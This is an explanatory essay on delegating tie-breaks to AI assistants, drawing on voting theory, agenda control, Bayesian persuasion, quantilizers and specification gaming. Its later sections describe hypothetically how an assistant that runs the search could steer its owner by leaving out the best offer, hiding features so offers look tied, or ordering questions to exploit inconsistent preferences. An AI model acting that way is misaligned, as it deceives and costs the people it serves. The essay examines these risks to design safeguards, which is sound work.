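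Covering everything that might matter would take far more work. Ten yes-or-no features can be combined in 1,024 ways. Ten numbers, one per feature, would be enough to rank those combinations if the value of each feature never depended on the others, but it often does. For example, the owner may not mind a long retention period if the supplier stores only an order number. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing AI goals to writing contracts, which also have to turn what people want into workable terms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that contracts routinely have gaps, partly because thinking through every possibility and drafting the terms is expensive.

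Designers of a very capable AI with a wide range of possible actions may have to supply an impractical amount of information to make a fixed goal safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on that amount. The bound grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome and with the number of alternatives the AI needs in case that outcome is out of reach. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the AI might need millions or billions of alternatives. The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but they argue that the requirement would probably remain enormous even for an AI that can generalize among similar outcomes.

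This result is less damaging to tie-breaking than it sounds, because it concerns an AI that searches a vast range of outcomes for whatever scores highest. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is safe. An owner who compares two cartons of paper only has to notice the important differences between the two offers, not describe every acceptable future.

But noticing the differences may be the hardest part. Marklund and colleagues observe that designers can usually fix a failure once they have identified it, but can't list every failure in advance. Similarly, the owner can't search for a missing feature she has never thought of. She could ask the assistant how the offers differ, but then the assistant could produce the tie through the facts it supplies. She might also miss a series of differences that are each too small to notice.

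Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the person look at the state of the world at regular intervals and give the AI a new goal that covers what she now cares about most. They prove that this can reliably make her better off, but only if the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up. If the AI might reduce an unmentioned attribute arbitrarily fast, her only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The method also assumes that she can see how the things she left out are changing. The office owner can see that her paper arrives on time at the agreed price, but she can't learn from the delivery what supplier B does with her data.

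Another of their remedies is to leave the attributes she hasn't mentioned unchanged. She doesn't have to list them if the assistant has another way to avoid changing them. For instance, when one of the tied offers comes from her usual supplier, the assistant could choose that offer. This avoids new problems as long as the supplier doesn't change its policies, but it preserves any existing ones.

More detail doesn't help with parity, because the owner already knows how the two pictures differ. If she gave exact weights to color and subject, she would be inventing a preference because the software requires one. In the desk example, Ann could find out how the rule works and decide whether she would rather help Ben or Cal. That would take the decision away from the assistant, but Ben and Cal would still have no say in it.

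Even a refinement that works may come too late. If the owner learns about supplier B's policy after a year of orders, she can add data retention to her ranking and buy from A after that, but supplier B will still have a year of her records.

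## The case that repeated tie-breaks decide outcomes

Even when the office owner's ranking omits nothing and no single choice harms her more than slightly, the harm can add up if each choice sets the starting point for the next. Groups are even more at risk, because a chair who only breaks ties can sometimes bring about a result that wasn't among the tied options.

### One owner and 401 cups of coffee

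*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes Luce's own version of the coffee example, which has 401 cups with from one to five cubes of sugar, in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker prefers one cube to five but is indifferent between neighboring cups, as in the row of 1,000 cups.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes formalized this pattern in a model that Suzuki uses. Each option x has a value u(x), and the threshold δ is fixed. The drinker prefers x to y only if u(x) > u(y) + δ, so she marks two options as equal whenever their values differ by δ or less. Her strict preferences are still transitive, even though her indifference is not.

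Suppose the office owner has this drinker's tastes and lets her assistant manage the coffee machine, which starts at one cube. Every morning the assistant may keep the current setting or raise it by a hundredth of a cube, and she has marked those two settings as equal. If it always raises the setting, she will be drinking five cubes after 400 mornings, although the assistant never chose a setting she ranked below the alternative.

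The k × e limit still holds here if small losses add up in the ordinary way. Let e be the harm that an extra hundredth of a cube does to one cup. After 400 choices, her morning coffee can be worse by at most 400e. The losses from the $50 purchases were spread across separate purchases, but here all 400 fall on the same cup, and 400e is the entire difference between coffee she likes and coffee she dislikes. This limit also covers only the last morning. She drank every cup along the way, so the full harm from one choice would include its effect on all later mornings.

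How far the setting drifts depends heavily on whether the assistant favors one direction. Suppose the machine can also go below one cube, and the assistant moves the setting one step up or down each morning. If it tosses a fair coin, the setting after 400 mornings will usually be within about 20 steps of where it began, or a fifth of a cube. If it moves up 60% of the time, the setting will on average be 80 steps higher, or four-fifths of a cube.

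The owner can prevent the drift by having the assistant compare each new setting with the original instead of yesterday's. If she notices any difference greater than a tenth of a cube, the setting can then never move further than that from where it started. This is easy with sugar but harder with something like the tone of a company's letters, which can change in many small ways without anyone keeping the first version.

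The philosopher Warren Quinn posed a harsher puzzle of the same kind. As White (2017) describes it, someone wears a device with a dial that goes up to 1,000. Each step up pays the wearer $10,000 and raises the voltage by too little to feel. At 1,000, he has received $10 million but is in so much pain that he would return it all to have the device turned off. Neighboring settings are not tied here, because the money always makes the higher one better. An agent that followed the wearer's preference between neighboring settings would therefore turn the dial all the way up without using any discretion.

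One reply is that some of the wearer's preferences must be mistaken. If all 1,000 steps together do more harm than $10 million is worth, the average step must do more harm than $10,000 is worth, whether or not he can feel it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reject dividing the total harm among the steps like this in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. They think the puzzle involves "vague projects", which have no definite moment of completion, and that the wearer should consider how his choices serve such a project.

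This dispute also affects the k × e limit. The limit is correct if the total harm can be divided among the steps, though it may be uncomfortably high. If the harm can't be divided, each step might do none by itself while the whole series does a great deal. Multiplying the number of steps by zero would then give a limit of zero, which is no use to the owner.

### Four voters and a winner from outside the tie

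Suppose four business partners are choosing among three offices, a, b and c. They have agreed to vote first between a and b, then between the winner and c. An AI assistant runs the meeting. It has no vote, but it breaks ties.

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | c | a |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | a | b | c |
| 4 | c | a | b |

The first vote is a 2–2 tie, because partners 1 and 2 prefer b while partners 3 and 4 prefer a. Suppose the assistant wants office c to win. It breaks the tie in favor of a, and c then beats a by 3 votes to 1. If it had picked b, b would have beaten c by 3 votes to 1. The assistant's choice between a and b was therefore in effect a choice between c and b, and three of the four partners prefer b.

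This can't happen to a single owner with a complete and transitive ranking. Suppose she ranks a and b equal. If she ranks c above a, she must also rank it above b, so c wins however the assistant breaks the tie. If she ranks c below a, it must also be below b, so it loses either way. If she ranks all three equal, all results are equally good. The same reasoning covers longer series, since an option from her top level never loses to one from a lower level.

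Each partner also has a complete and transitive ranking, but majority voting does not produce one. By majority vote, a ties with b and b beats c, so transitivity would require a to beat c, but a loses to c 3–1. The Marquis de Condorcet described a better-known example of the same problem in 1785. His example has no ties. One majority prefers the first option to the second, another prefers the second to the third, and another prefers the third to the first.

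A single owner could have the same problem if her assistant compared offers by counting features. It might compare two offers on price, speed, paper quality and the seller's reputation, and prefer the one that does better on more of the four. If those features rank three offers the way the partners rank the offices, the assistant faces the same tie and has the same power over the result. Giving each offer a single total score avoids this, because numerical order is always transitive. But, as Wang pointed out, a single score can make a hard choice look like an exact tie.

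### How far a chair can steer a vote

Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh (2013), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?*, study when a chair can make a favored candidate win just by choosing how to break ties. They assume that the chair knows how everyone voted. This assumption is natural here because someone who breaks a tie has usually seen the votes, though critics often object to it in research on rigged elections.

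If the only tie comes at the end, the chair can do no more than pick one of the tied winners. Many familiar rules work this way, including plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first choices wins.

The chair can reach more results when a vote has several rounds. Under the single transferable vote, the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out in each round, and that candidate's votes go to the voters' next choices. Suppose ten people vote on candidates p, q and r:

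- Four put r first.
- Three put p first and q second.
- Three put q first and r second.

Candidates p and q tie for last place, so the chair must eliminate one of them. If p is eliminated, q picks up three votes and beats r by 6–4. If q is eliminated, r picks up three votes and beats p by 7–3. As with the offices, the chair can make r win even though r wasn't in the tie.

Some rules with several rounds don't give the chair this opportunity. Nanson's rule, for example, gives candidates points for their place on each ballot and removes everyone below the average score. Mattei and colleagues point out that the chair breaks ties under this rule only in the final round.

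It also matters whether the chair has to break ties consistently. In one of their examples, a knockout tournament in which a candidate appears more than once, the favored candidate wins only if the chair breaks ties for c over b, b over a, and a over c. A chair who had to follow one fixed order of candidates couldn't do this.

Finding the right combination of tie-breaks can be difficult. For the single transferable vote and some other rules that eliminate candidates one at a time, the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Mattei and colleagues prove that the problem can be NP-complete even for rules with only two stages. In one such rule, voters first veto candidates until half are gone, and the rest then compete under plurality voting.

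The number of stages is a little misleading, though, because the first stage can contain a very large tie. In the proof, every voter vetoes the same candidate, which leaves the others tied, and the chair decides which of them advance. With 40 candidates, the chair would keep 20 of the remaining 39, and there are about 69 billion ways to do that.

This difficulty is not a reliable protection. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and Mattei and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not reflect how hard manipulation is in practice. They cite research in which manipulation is often easy on average. Small cases are also easy, since a chair who faces ten two-way ties has at most 1,024 ways to break them, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. The proofs also concern a chair who wants certainty about one particular candidate, but an assistant with a simple bias, such as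 always favoring the first name on a list, may change the result without calculating anything.

Groups can also replace the chair's discretion with a rule for tied candidates, but some rules are much easier to exploit than others. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) compares two rules for elections with a preliminary round. One sends everyone who ties for first in that round to the final, and the other eliminates them all.

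Suppose voters may approve of as many candidates as they like, and x and y get six approvals each while z gets five. A chair who can divide up the candidates puts x and y in a preliminary round and sends z straight to the final. z wins unopposed if tied candidates are eliminated, but loses if they advance. Hemaspaandra and colleagues conclude that breaking ties is "far from a minor issue." They prove that under approval voting, a chair can never make a losing candidate the sole winner by dividing up the candidates if tied candidates advance. If tied candidates are eliminated, a fast method can find a division that works whenever one exists.

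### What a casting vote is worth

A chair who votes only to break ties can affect outcomes only when ties occur. Suppose 100 members vote yes or no, each as if by tossing a fair coin, and the chair votes only if they split 50–50. The probability of a tie is the number of ways to choose 50 members out of 100, divided by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8%.

An ordinary member is no more powerful than the chair. The chair can be counted as a 101st voter who also votes by coin toss. A member's vote then changes the result only when the other 99 members and the chair split 50–50, which has the same 8% probability. So in this model, a group that lets an AI system break ties and do nothing else gives it as much power as a member with a full vote.

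The figure depends on group size. With four voters, the chance of a tie is 37.5%, and with 10,000 it is about 0.8%. It also depends on the assumption that members are evenly divided and vote independently. If each of the 100 members votes yes with 60% probability, the chance of a tie falls to about 1%.

Political parties can have the opposite effect, because members who vote in two equal blocs will tie repeatedly. After the 2020 elections left the US Senate split 50–50, Vice President Kamala Harris cast 15 tie-breaking votes in her first year. She went on to cast 33 in total, more than any other vice president.

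Some chairs have an ordinary vote as well as the power to break ties. Bolle and Otto (2022) note in *The flip side of power* that such a chair is decisive more often than the other members when members vote at random. In a committee of four, for instance, the chair decides the outcome whenever the other three split 2–1, which happens 75% of the time. Each of the others is decisive only 25% of the time. If an outsider broke the ties instead, the outsider and all four members would each be decisive 37.5% of the time.

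### When tie-breaking power backfires

These probabilities are calculated as if each vote were a coin toss. If members vote strategically, the power to break ties can hurt the person who has it. Robin Farquharson described this "chair's paradox" in 1969, and *Paradox Pair* (Bellenot, 2019) sets it in a hiring committee. In the version below, three members choose among three applicants, and the applicant with the most votes gets the job. If each applicant gets one vote, the chair's vote decides.

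| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Adams | Brown | Clark |
| Yara | Clark | Adams | Brown |
| Zach | Brown | Clark | Adams |

If all three vote for their favorites, there is a three-way tie and the chair picks Adams. But suppose they know one another's preferences and vote strategically:

1. The chair votes for Adams. If Yara and Zach agree on someone, her vote makes no difference, and if they disagree, whoever she votes for wins.
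2. Yara expects this. Adams will win unless she and Zach vote for the same person, and the only applicant she prefers to Adams is Clark, so she votes for Clark.
3. Zach can now vote for Brown, which creates a tie that the chair will break for Adams, his last choice. Or he can join Yara and get Clark, his second choice. He votes for Clark.

Clark gets the job by 2 votes to 1, and the chair ends up with her last choice. Because the preferences form a circle, the same reasoning shows that Brown would win if Yara held the casting vote, and Adams would win if Zach held it. Who gets the job depends on who holds the casting vote, even though none of these votes ends in a tie.

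The prediction depends on how people reason about each other's votes. *Where Power Resides in Committees* (Granic and Wagner, 2018) finds five combinations of votes in which no member could do better by changing only her own vote. Farquharson's analysis singles out the paradoxical one by repeatedly removing voting strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Game theorists disagree about that procedure, so *The Trembling Chairman Paradox* (Alós-Ferrer, 2022) tests the result without it.

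Alós-Ferrer first asks which combinations of votes remain stable if members occasionally vote for the wrong person by mistake. There are two: the paradoxical outcome, and one in which the chair gets her first choice. In the hiring example, the second outcome occurs when Yara settles for Adams while Zach votes for Brown. Only the paradoxical outcome remains stable if members are also much less likely to make mistakes with worse consequences for themselves, so his analysis supports the paradox only under that condition.

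The chair's disadvantage also depends partly on assuming that nobody ever ranks two options equal. *The Chairman's Paradox Revisited* (2007) considers every possible combination of preferences in a three-member committee with three options. It finds that, when members vote strategically, the chair is less likely than the others to get what she wants if everyone has strict preferences, but more likely if members may also be indifferent between options.

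Real people also seem less strategic than the theory requires. Granic and Wagner ran two laboratory experiments with the same pattern of preferences as in the hiring example. The theory predicts that the chair will never get her first choice, but she got it considerably more often than that, mostly because one of the other members sided with her. That member was more likely to side with her when she had earned the position by doing well on a word-coding task, even though doing so cost the member money. It made no difference whether the instructions called her the "chair" or a "member." In the earlier *Tie-Breaking Power in Committees*, Wagner and Granic (2017) attribute most of the chair's advantage to the others' limited strategic skill, and only part of it to her breaking ties.

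The paradox can limit a chair's power only if the other members know what she wants. Yara and Zach vote together because they can predict that a tie will go to Adams. If they had given the casting vote to an AI system and assumed it had no favorite, they would have had no reason to vote for anyone but their first choices. A hidden lean toward Adams would then have decided the outcome.

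## The case that whoever prepares the options controls the ties

In most of the examples so far, the options were already set when the assistant broke the tie. An assistant that prepares the options can also decide which ties arise. Work in economics and political science suggests that creating ties is usually worth far more than breaking them, because someone who can make a decision-maker indifferent can usually get her to slightly prefer the option they want.

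### The worst budget a voter will accept

Suppose a town votes on its school budget. The school board writes the proposal and wants as much money as possible. The typical voter wants to spend $50 million, and she dislikes each dollar above that as much as each dollar below it. If the voters reject the proposal, the budget falls back to $20 million.

The board proposes $80 million. That is $30 million more than the voter wants, and the fallback is $30 million less, so she ranks them equal. If she approves proposals when indifferent, the board gets $80 million. If she rejects them, the board can ask for $79.9 million, which she prefers to the fallback. How she breaks ties therefore changes the board's budget by at most $100,000, while writing the proposal gets the board about $30 million more than she wants.

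This example follows the "setter model" in Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), where a setter makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The two economists assume, "arbitrarily - and unimportantly," that indifferent voters say yes.

The fallback matters much more. With a fallback of $40 million, the board could get no more than $60 million, but with a fallback of zero it could get $100 million. So voters may be better off if the board can spend some money without asking them. If it needs approval for every dollar, it can threaten to close the schools, which is a much stronger threat than it has when it can already spend $40 million.

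Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model in Oregon, where each school district's fallback depended on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. They predicted that districts with a low 1916 base would now spend more, other things being equal. The model leaves out a lot, including uncertainty about what voters want. In a later essay, *The Setter Model* (2012), Rosenthal acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

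The office owner can face the same kind of offer. Suppose she would pay up to $60 for a carton of paper rather than run out, although several sellers charge $40. If her assistant shows her a single offer at $59.90 and asks her to approve it or go without, she will approve it. She pays $19.90 more than she needed to, even though the assistant hasn't broken a tie.

### An investigation that leaves the judge undecided

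A setter can also create a tie by controlling information. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example, in which a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He has to report his findings truthfully, but he chooses what to investigate and how.

Suppose there are 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty, and the judge can't tell which. She considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad. Without evidence she acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation identified exactly who was guilty, she would convict those 30.

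The prosecutor does better with a less accurate investigation:

- It incriminates all 30 guilty defendants.
- It also incriminates three-sevenths of the 70 innocent defendants, which is another 30.
- It clears the other 40.

When the judge sees an incriminating result, she knows that 30 of the 60 people with that result are guilty. The chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers, so she convicts all 60. She does this knowing that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

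The investigation doesn't help her decide more cases correctly. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, which is again 70.

If the judge acquitted whenever she was undecided, this investigation would produce no convictions. But a prosecutor who knew that could make it slightly more accurate, so that it incriminated only 29 innocent people. An incriminating result would then mean a 30/59 chance of guilt, or about 50.8%, and the judge would convict 59 people. By adjusting the probabilities more finely, he could bring the conviction rate as close to 60% as he liked. Changing how the judge breaks ties therefore protects at most a tiny fraction of the innocent if the prosecutor knows about the change in advance.

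### Ties that no evidence can break

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, ask when the prosecutor can do equally well however the judge breaks ties. If the judge has a finite number of options, he can do so when each option would be her only best choice under some possible belief. For example, conviction is her only best choice if she is sure of guilt. The prosecutor can then provide slightly stronger evidence instead of relying on her to break a tie in his favor. Lipnowski and his colleagues also show that this usually works even if the prosecutor has a small chance of being able to tamper with the results secretly.

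But it doesn't work if two options are tied whatever the evidence shows. In one of the paper's examples, a judge considers life imprisonment and the death penalty equivalent sentences for a guilty defendant. The prosecutor prefers life imprisonment to acquittal, but thinks the death penalty is immoral and would rather see the defendant acquitted than sentenced to death. No evidence about guilt can make the judge prefer one sentence to the other.

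Here 25 out of 100 defendants are guilty, so the prosecutor can get 50 convictions by incriminating 25 innocent people as well. How the judge breaks the tie now matters as much to him as the investigation. If she chooses life imprisonment, he gets 50 results he likes, but if she chooses death, he gets 50 that he considers worse than acquittal, and he would have done better to give her no evidence.

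Such cases are common in ordinary rankings because people deliberately ignore some differences, although the probability of getting one would be zero if someone drew the judge's payoffs at random from a continuous range. An owner who cares only about the paper, the price and the delivery date will rank identical offers from sellers A and B equal, whatever she learns about the sellers. The claim that tie-breaking is worth little is therefore too strong for an assistant that can't change the offers. But an assistant that also runs the search doesn't need to break the tie, since it can get seller A the order by leaving seller B off the list.

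### Several proposals in a row

A setter who makes a series of proposals may not need ties. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a committee of three that has to choose among four policies.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
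| 3 | y | z | w | x |

The current policy is z. The chair has no vote but makes the proposals, and she likes w best, then x, y and z. All three members prefer z to w, so she would lose if she proposed w first. Instead she proposes y, which beats z with the votes of members 2 and 3. Then she proposes x, which beats y with the votes of members 1 and 2. Finally she proposes w, which beats x with the votes of members 1 and 3. The committee ends up with w, which every member considers worse than z.

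In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when policies vary in several ways at once, a chair who sets the agenda can generally reach any outcome she wants if members think only about the current vote. His 1979 paper, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. A suitable agenda can even lead to options that are worse for everyone.

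In practice, chairs probably have less freedom. Feld, Grofman and Miller find in *Limits on Agenda Control* that a committee is much easier to move toward the center of its members' views than away from it. They expect plausible agendas to end near that center.

Members could also think ahead. If the chair had to announce all her proposals in advance, far-sighted members in this example would hold her to x, her second choice. But Ali and colleagues show that she still gets w if she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. With three rounds, the members can work backward from the end:

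1. In the last round, the chair will propose her favorite among the policies that can beat the current one. She can turn z into y, y into x, or x into w.
2. Suppose y is the current policy in the second round and she proposes x. If x passes, the last round will lead to w. If it fails, the last round will lead to x. Members 1 and 3 prefer w, so they vote for the proposal.
3. In the first round she proposes y. If it passes, the result will be w. If it fails, z remains, and the chair can still get from z to x in two rounds. Members 1 and 3 again prefer w to x, so y passes.

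Member 1 has voted to replace her first choice with her last, and she was right to, given what would have followed. All three members would be better off if they could bind themselves to reject every proposal, but without a binding promise, members 2 and 3 would accept y in the last round.

The general result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which holds when every policy except the chair's favorite has an alternative that she and a majority both strictly prefer. Under this condition, the chair gets her favorite policy from any starting point if there are enough rounds. When the number of policies is finite and nobody ranks two of them equal, she needs at most one round fewer than the number of policies. Without manipulability, there are some starting points from which she can't get her favorite.

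The condition almost always holds in standard models where policies differ along three or more dimensions, and it holds when a group divides money. It usually fails when there is only one dimension. The school board, for example, can't get $80 million approved and then move up to $90 million, because the typical voter would reject the increase. The condition also fails for a single owner with a complete and transitive ranking, unless she and the assistant have the same favorite. A long series of proposals therefore gives an assistant much less power over one consistent person than over a committee.

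The chair also needs a deadline, because earlier research found that her power is severely limited if the committee can reconsider indefinitely. Ali and colleagues point out that this gives her a reason to invent a deadline if there isn't one.

Ties matter little here too. When policies vary continuously, the chair gets almost exactly what she wants even if members break ties against her, as long as each member always breaks the same tie the same way. If members break the same tie differently on different occasions, her power can be more limited.

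### Choosing which questions to ask

Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, study a chair who, unlike the one in that example, doesn't know how everyone will vote. Her committee has to rank a set of options by voting on two at a time, and she chooses the pairs. If the committee has put A above B and B above C, then A goes above C without a vote.

The chair doesn't know the votes in advance, but she can always reach a ranking that she couldn't clearly have improved on if she had. Curello and Sinander note that the same model fits a single leader with inconsistent judgments and a "crafty advisor" who chooses the questions. That is close to the situation of an owner and an AI assistant.

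Suppose the owner prefers supplier A to B and B to C, but prefers C to A. The assistant likes A best and C least, and doesn't know what the owner will say. It first asks her to compare B and C, and she chooses B. Then it asks about A and B, and she chooses A. A now goes above C automatically, so the final ranking is A, B, C, which is the one the assistant wanted. If its second question had been about A and C, she would have chosen C, and A would have finished last.

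That second question would have been one of two errors the chair has to avoid, because it gives up a chance to get a favorable comparison without asking. The other is to compare a favored option with one low on the list when a higher one is available, because if the favored option loses, it automatically falls below the higher one too. One method that avoids both starts with the two options the chair likes least and adds the others in order, ending with her favorite. Each new option faces the top of the list first and moves down only when it loses.

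The assistant gains nothing if the owner's answers are consistent, because every order of questions then produces the same ranking. The result also assumes that earlier questions don't change her later answers. She could reveal the inconsistency by asking to compare A and C directly, but she would have to notice that the assistant had skipped that question.

### How a pass mark made 127 candidates equal

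Ties can also come from the way someone sorts the options. A British employment tribunal heard such a case, *Mr M Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police*, in December 2018. Section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 lets employers favor a candidate from an underrepresented group in some circumstances, but only over someone who is no better qualified. At Work Partnership's *Positive action* explains that this in effect lets employers use group membership as a tie-breaker.

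In its 2017/18 recruitment round, Cheshire Police interviewed 182 candidates and passed 127 of them. The interviewers had taken detailed notes, but the force recorded only a pass or a fail and treated everyone who passed as equal. It had 85 places and gave priority to women and to candidates who were from ethnic minorities, LGBT or disabled. People who already worked for the force came later in the order, and it filled the remaining places using scores from an earlier assessment. Furlong, a white heterosexual man, passed the interview but didn't get a place.

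The tribunal unanimously found that the force had discriminated against Furlong because of his race, sex and sexual orientation. It accepted that the force had reasonable grounds to think these groups were underrepresented, and Furlong agreed that increasing diversity was a legitimate aim. But the tribunal didn't accept that 127 people could be equally suitable. The interview forms showed clear differences, with one candidate scoring 27 out of 33 and another passing even though the panel thought she wasn't ready for the job. The force had also gone back to scores to fill the last places, which undermined its claim that the candidates were equal. The tribunal also found that the force had a policy of favoring these groups, which section 159 doesn't allow.

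The size of the tie determined how much the tie-breaker could decide. If the force had ranked the candidates by interview performance, a tie-breaker would have mattered only for those tied around 85th place. Because it declared all 127 equal, its priorities could affect every place.

The case doesn't settle how close two candidates must be to count as equal. Government guidance quoted in the judgment says that scores of 71% and 91% don't normally show equal merit just because both are above a 70% pass mark. But the judgment also quotes an adviser to the European Court of Justice who called absolute equality between candidates a "fiction." Employers who use tie-breakers therefore have to choose some range of scores to treat as equal. The judgment is also a first-instance decision, so it doesn't bind other courts.

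### An assistant that searches, summarizes and picks

Many AI assistants do all three jobs, so it helps to identify which job causes a given loss. Suppose the owner wants a cleaning firm. After fees, firm P would leave her $200 a month better off, while Q and R would each leave her $140 better off. The assistant favors R.

If she finds and ranks the firms herself, P comes first and the assistant has to hire it. If the assistant runs the search, it can leave P out. She then ranks Q and R equal, the assistant picks R, and she loses $60 a month. The tie-break itself costs her nothing, since she would lose the same $60 by tossing a coin between Q and R.

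The assistant could also include P but not mention that its fee covers window cleaning, which is worth $60 a month to her. All three firms would then look equal, and the assistant could pick R without saying anything false. A label such as "meets your requirements" can have the same effect if it covers firms of very different quality, as the police force's pass mark did. This can happen even when the assistant isn't trying to favor anyone, since it may use a crude label simply to keep the summary short.

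Taking away the assistant's right to break ties would help her very little here. If a coin toss decided between Q and R instead, the assistant might fail to get R half the time, but it could avoid that by dropping Q from the list too. So a rule that an assistant may choose only among options the owner ranks equal protects her much less when the assistant also decides which options she sees.

None of these models or cases was about AI, and the models mostly assume a setter with a definite goal. An assistant may have no favorite firm, but if it has one, it may be better able than a school board to exploit the owner's preferences, because it may have a record of everything she has bought, approved and turned down.

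### Keeping the search to herself

A defender can reply that these are all objections to agenda-setting. If the owner gathers the offers, reads the terms and ranks them herself, the assistant can't create a tie, and the case for letting it break one is unaffected. This is correct, and the zero-loss argument already assumed that the owner prepares the options herself.

But searching takes most of the time. Suppose finding and comparing offers takes 15 minutes per purchase, while choosing between two equal offers takes 10 seconds. Over 200 purchases, the owner would spend 50 hours searching and save only about 33 minutes by delegating the ties. Romer and Rosenthal make a similar point about politics, where controlled agendas seem to minimize the effort needed to reach decisions, even though they give the agenda setter so much power.

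She could delegate the search and still limit how much she can lose. She could let a second assistant add offers to the list, since the setter's power comes from being the only one who can make proposals. This costs more, and it may not help if both assistants use the same model and overlook the same firms. She could also ask for the scores or facts behind each label, although that gives her more to read, and the assistant still chooses which facts to report.

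The owner's easiest protection may be a better fallback. If she arranges a standing offer of $42 a carton from a seller she found herself, she no longer has to choose between the assistant's proposal and running out of paper. She would reject anything above $42 for the same paper and delivery, so the most she could overpay, compared with the $40 offers, falls from nearly $20 a carton to $2. She would need to repeat the search only when prices change.

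## The case for settling ties by lot or by fixed rule

One could accept these objections and take the choice away from the assistant. The owner still ranks the offers, but a random draw or a fixed rule breaks the ties, and the assistant only places the order.

### What a uniform draw guarantees

Suppose the owner has 100 tied offers, and one of them has a hidden $10,000 loss. A uniform draw picks that offer 1% of the time, so the draw costs her $100 on average. An assistant that knew about the loss would pick that offer every time if it were hostile, costing her $10,000, and would avoid it if it were helpful, costing her nothing.

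Whether she should use a draw therefore depends on how far she trusts the assistant. If it knows which offer is bad and is either helpful or hostile, letting it choose costs her an average of $10,000 times the probability that it is hostile. This is more than the draw's average cost of $100 if the probability is above 1%. If only two offers were tied and one was bad, the draw would cost $5,000 on average and would be better only if the assistant was more likely hostile than not. The draw is most useful when many options are tied and few of them are bad.

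A uniform draw is the simplest case of a quantilizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced this design by Jessica Taylor in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q.

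Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the property that makes this safer than always taking the top action. If the trusted distribution gives action a the probability D(a), the quantilizer takes a with a probability of at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of a, which is never negative. The expected cost is then at most

Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a),

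or 1/q times the expected cost under the trusted distribution. Picking from the top 10% multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100.

In the example, the trusted distribution gives each offer a 1% chance, and its expected cost is $100. A draw from all 100 offers has q = 1, so the expected cost stays at $100. If software scored the offers and drew from the ten with the highest scores, the expected cost could rise to $1,000, because the bad offer might be among them. Taking only the top offer could cost $10,000, the same as with the hostile assistant.

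This works only if the owner draws from the whole tie. Carey notes that a quantilizer may put actions with equal scores in any order. Someone who draws from the "top ten" of 100 tied offers can therefore choose which ten to include, and could include the bad one every time.

Two further results favor drawing lots. Carey proves that if an action's hidden value could be arbitrarily good or bad, only sampling from the trusted distribution itself gives any guarantee, provided that distribution's average hidden loss is limited. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies software that scores candidate plans. If the errors in the scores vary at least as much as the scores themselves, no way of favoring some plans is guaranteed to do better than weighting them all equally. Tied options have identical scores, so errors of any size meet this condition.

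Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading scores, such as pinball, where a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, the quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximize the score. But in two of them, including the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than systems that simply imitated human players.

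All these guarantees depend on the trusted distribution. If 60 of the 100 offers hid the loss, a uniform draw would cost $6,000 on average. MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If harm comes only from taking the same risky action twice in a row, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% could make each step 10 times as likely and the harmful pair 100 times as likely. Drawing from the whole tie avoids this multiplication, but ordinary losses still add up. Over 200 purchases, each with one bad offer in 100, the owner would lose $20,000 on average and have an 87% chance of at least one bad purchase.

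### Rules that settle ties in advance

The British House of Commons has long used a fixed rule for ties. In 1867, its members split 108–108 on a motion about religious restrictions on fellowships at Trinity College, Dublin. The Speaker, John Evelyn Denison, voted against the motion because he thought any decision needed a majority. Speakers now follow Speaker Denison's rule, voting for further debate where possible and otherwise for the status quo.

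The rule can require either a yes or a no. In April 2019, Speaker John Bercow voted no when members split 310–310 on an amendment during the Brexit debates. In December 2025, Deputy Speaker Caroline Nokes voted yes after a 100–100 split on whether to let a member introduce a bill about a customs union with the EU. Neither vote shows what Bercow or Nokes thought of the proposal, and anyone who knows the rule can check that they followed it.

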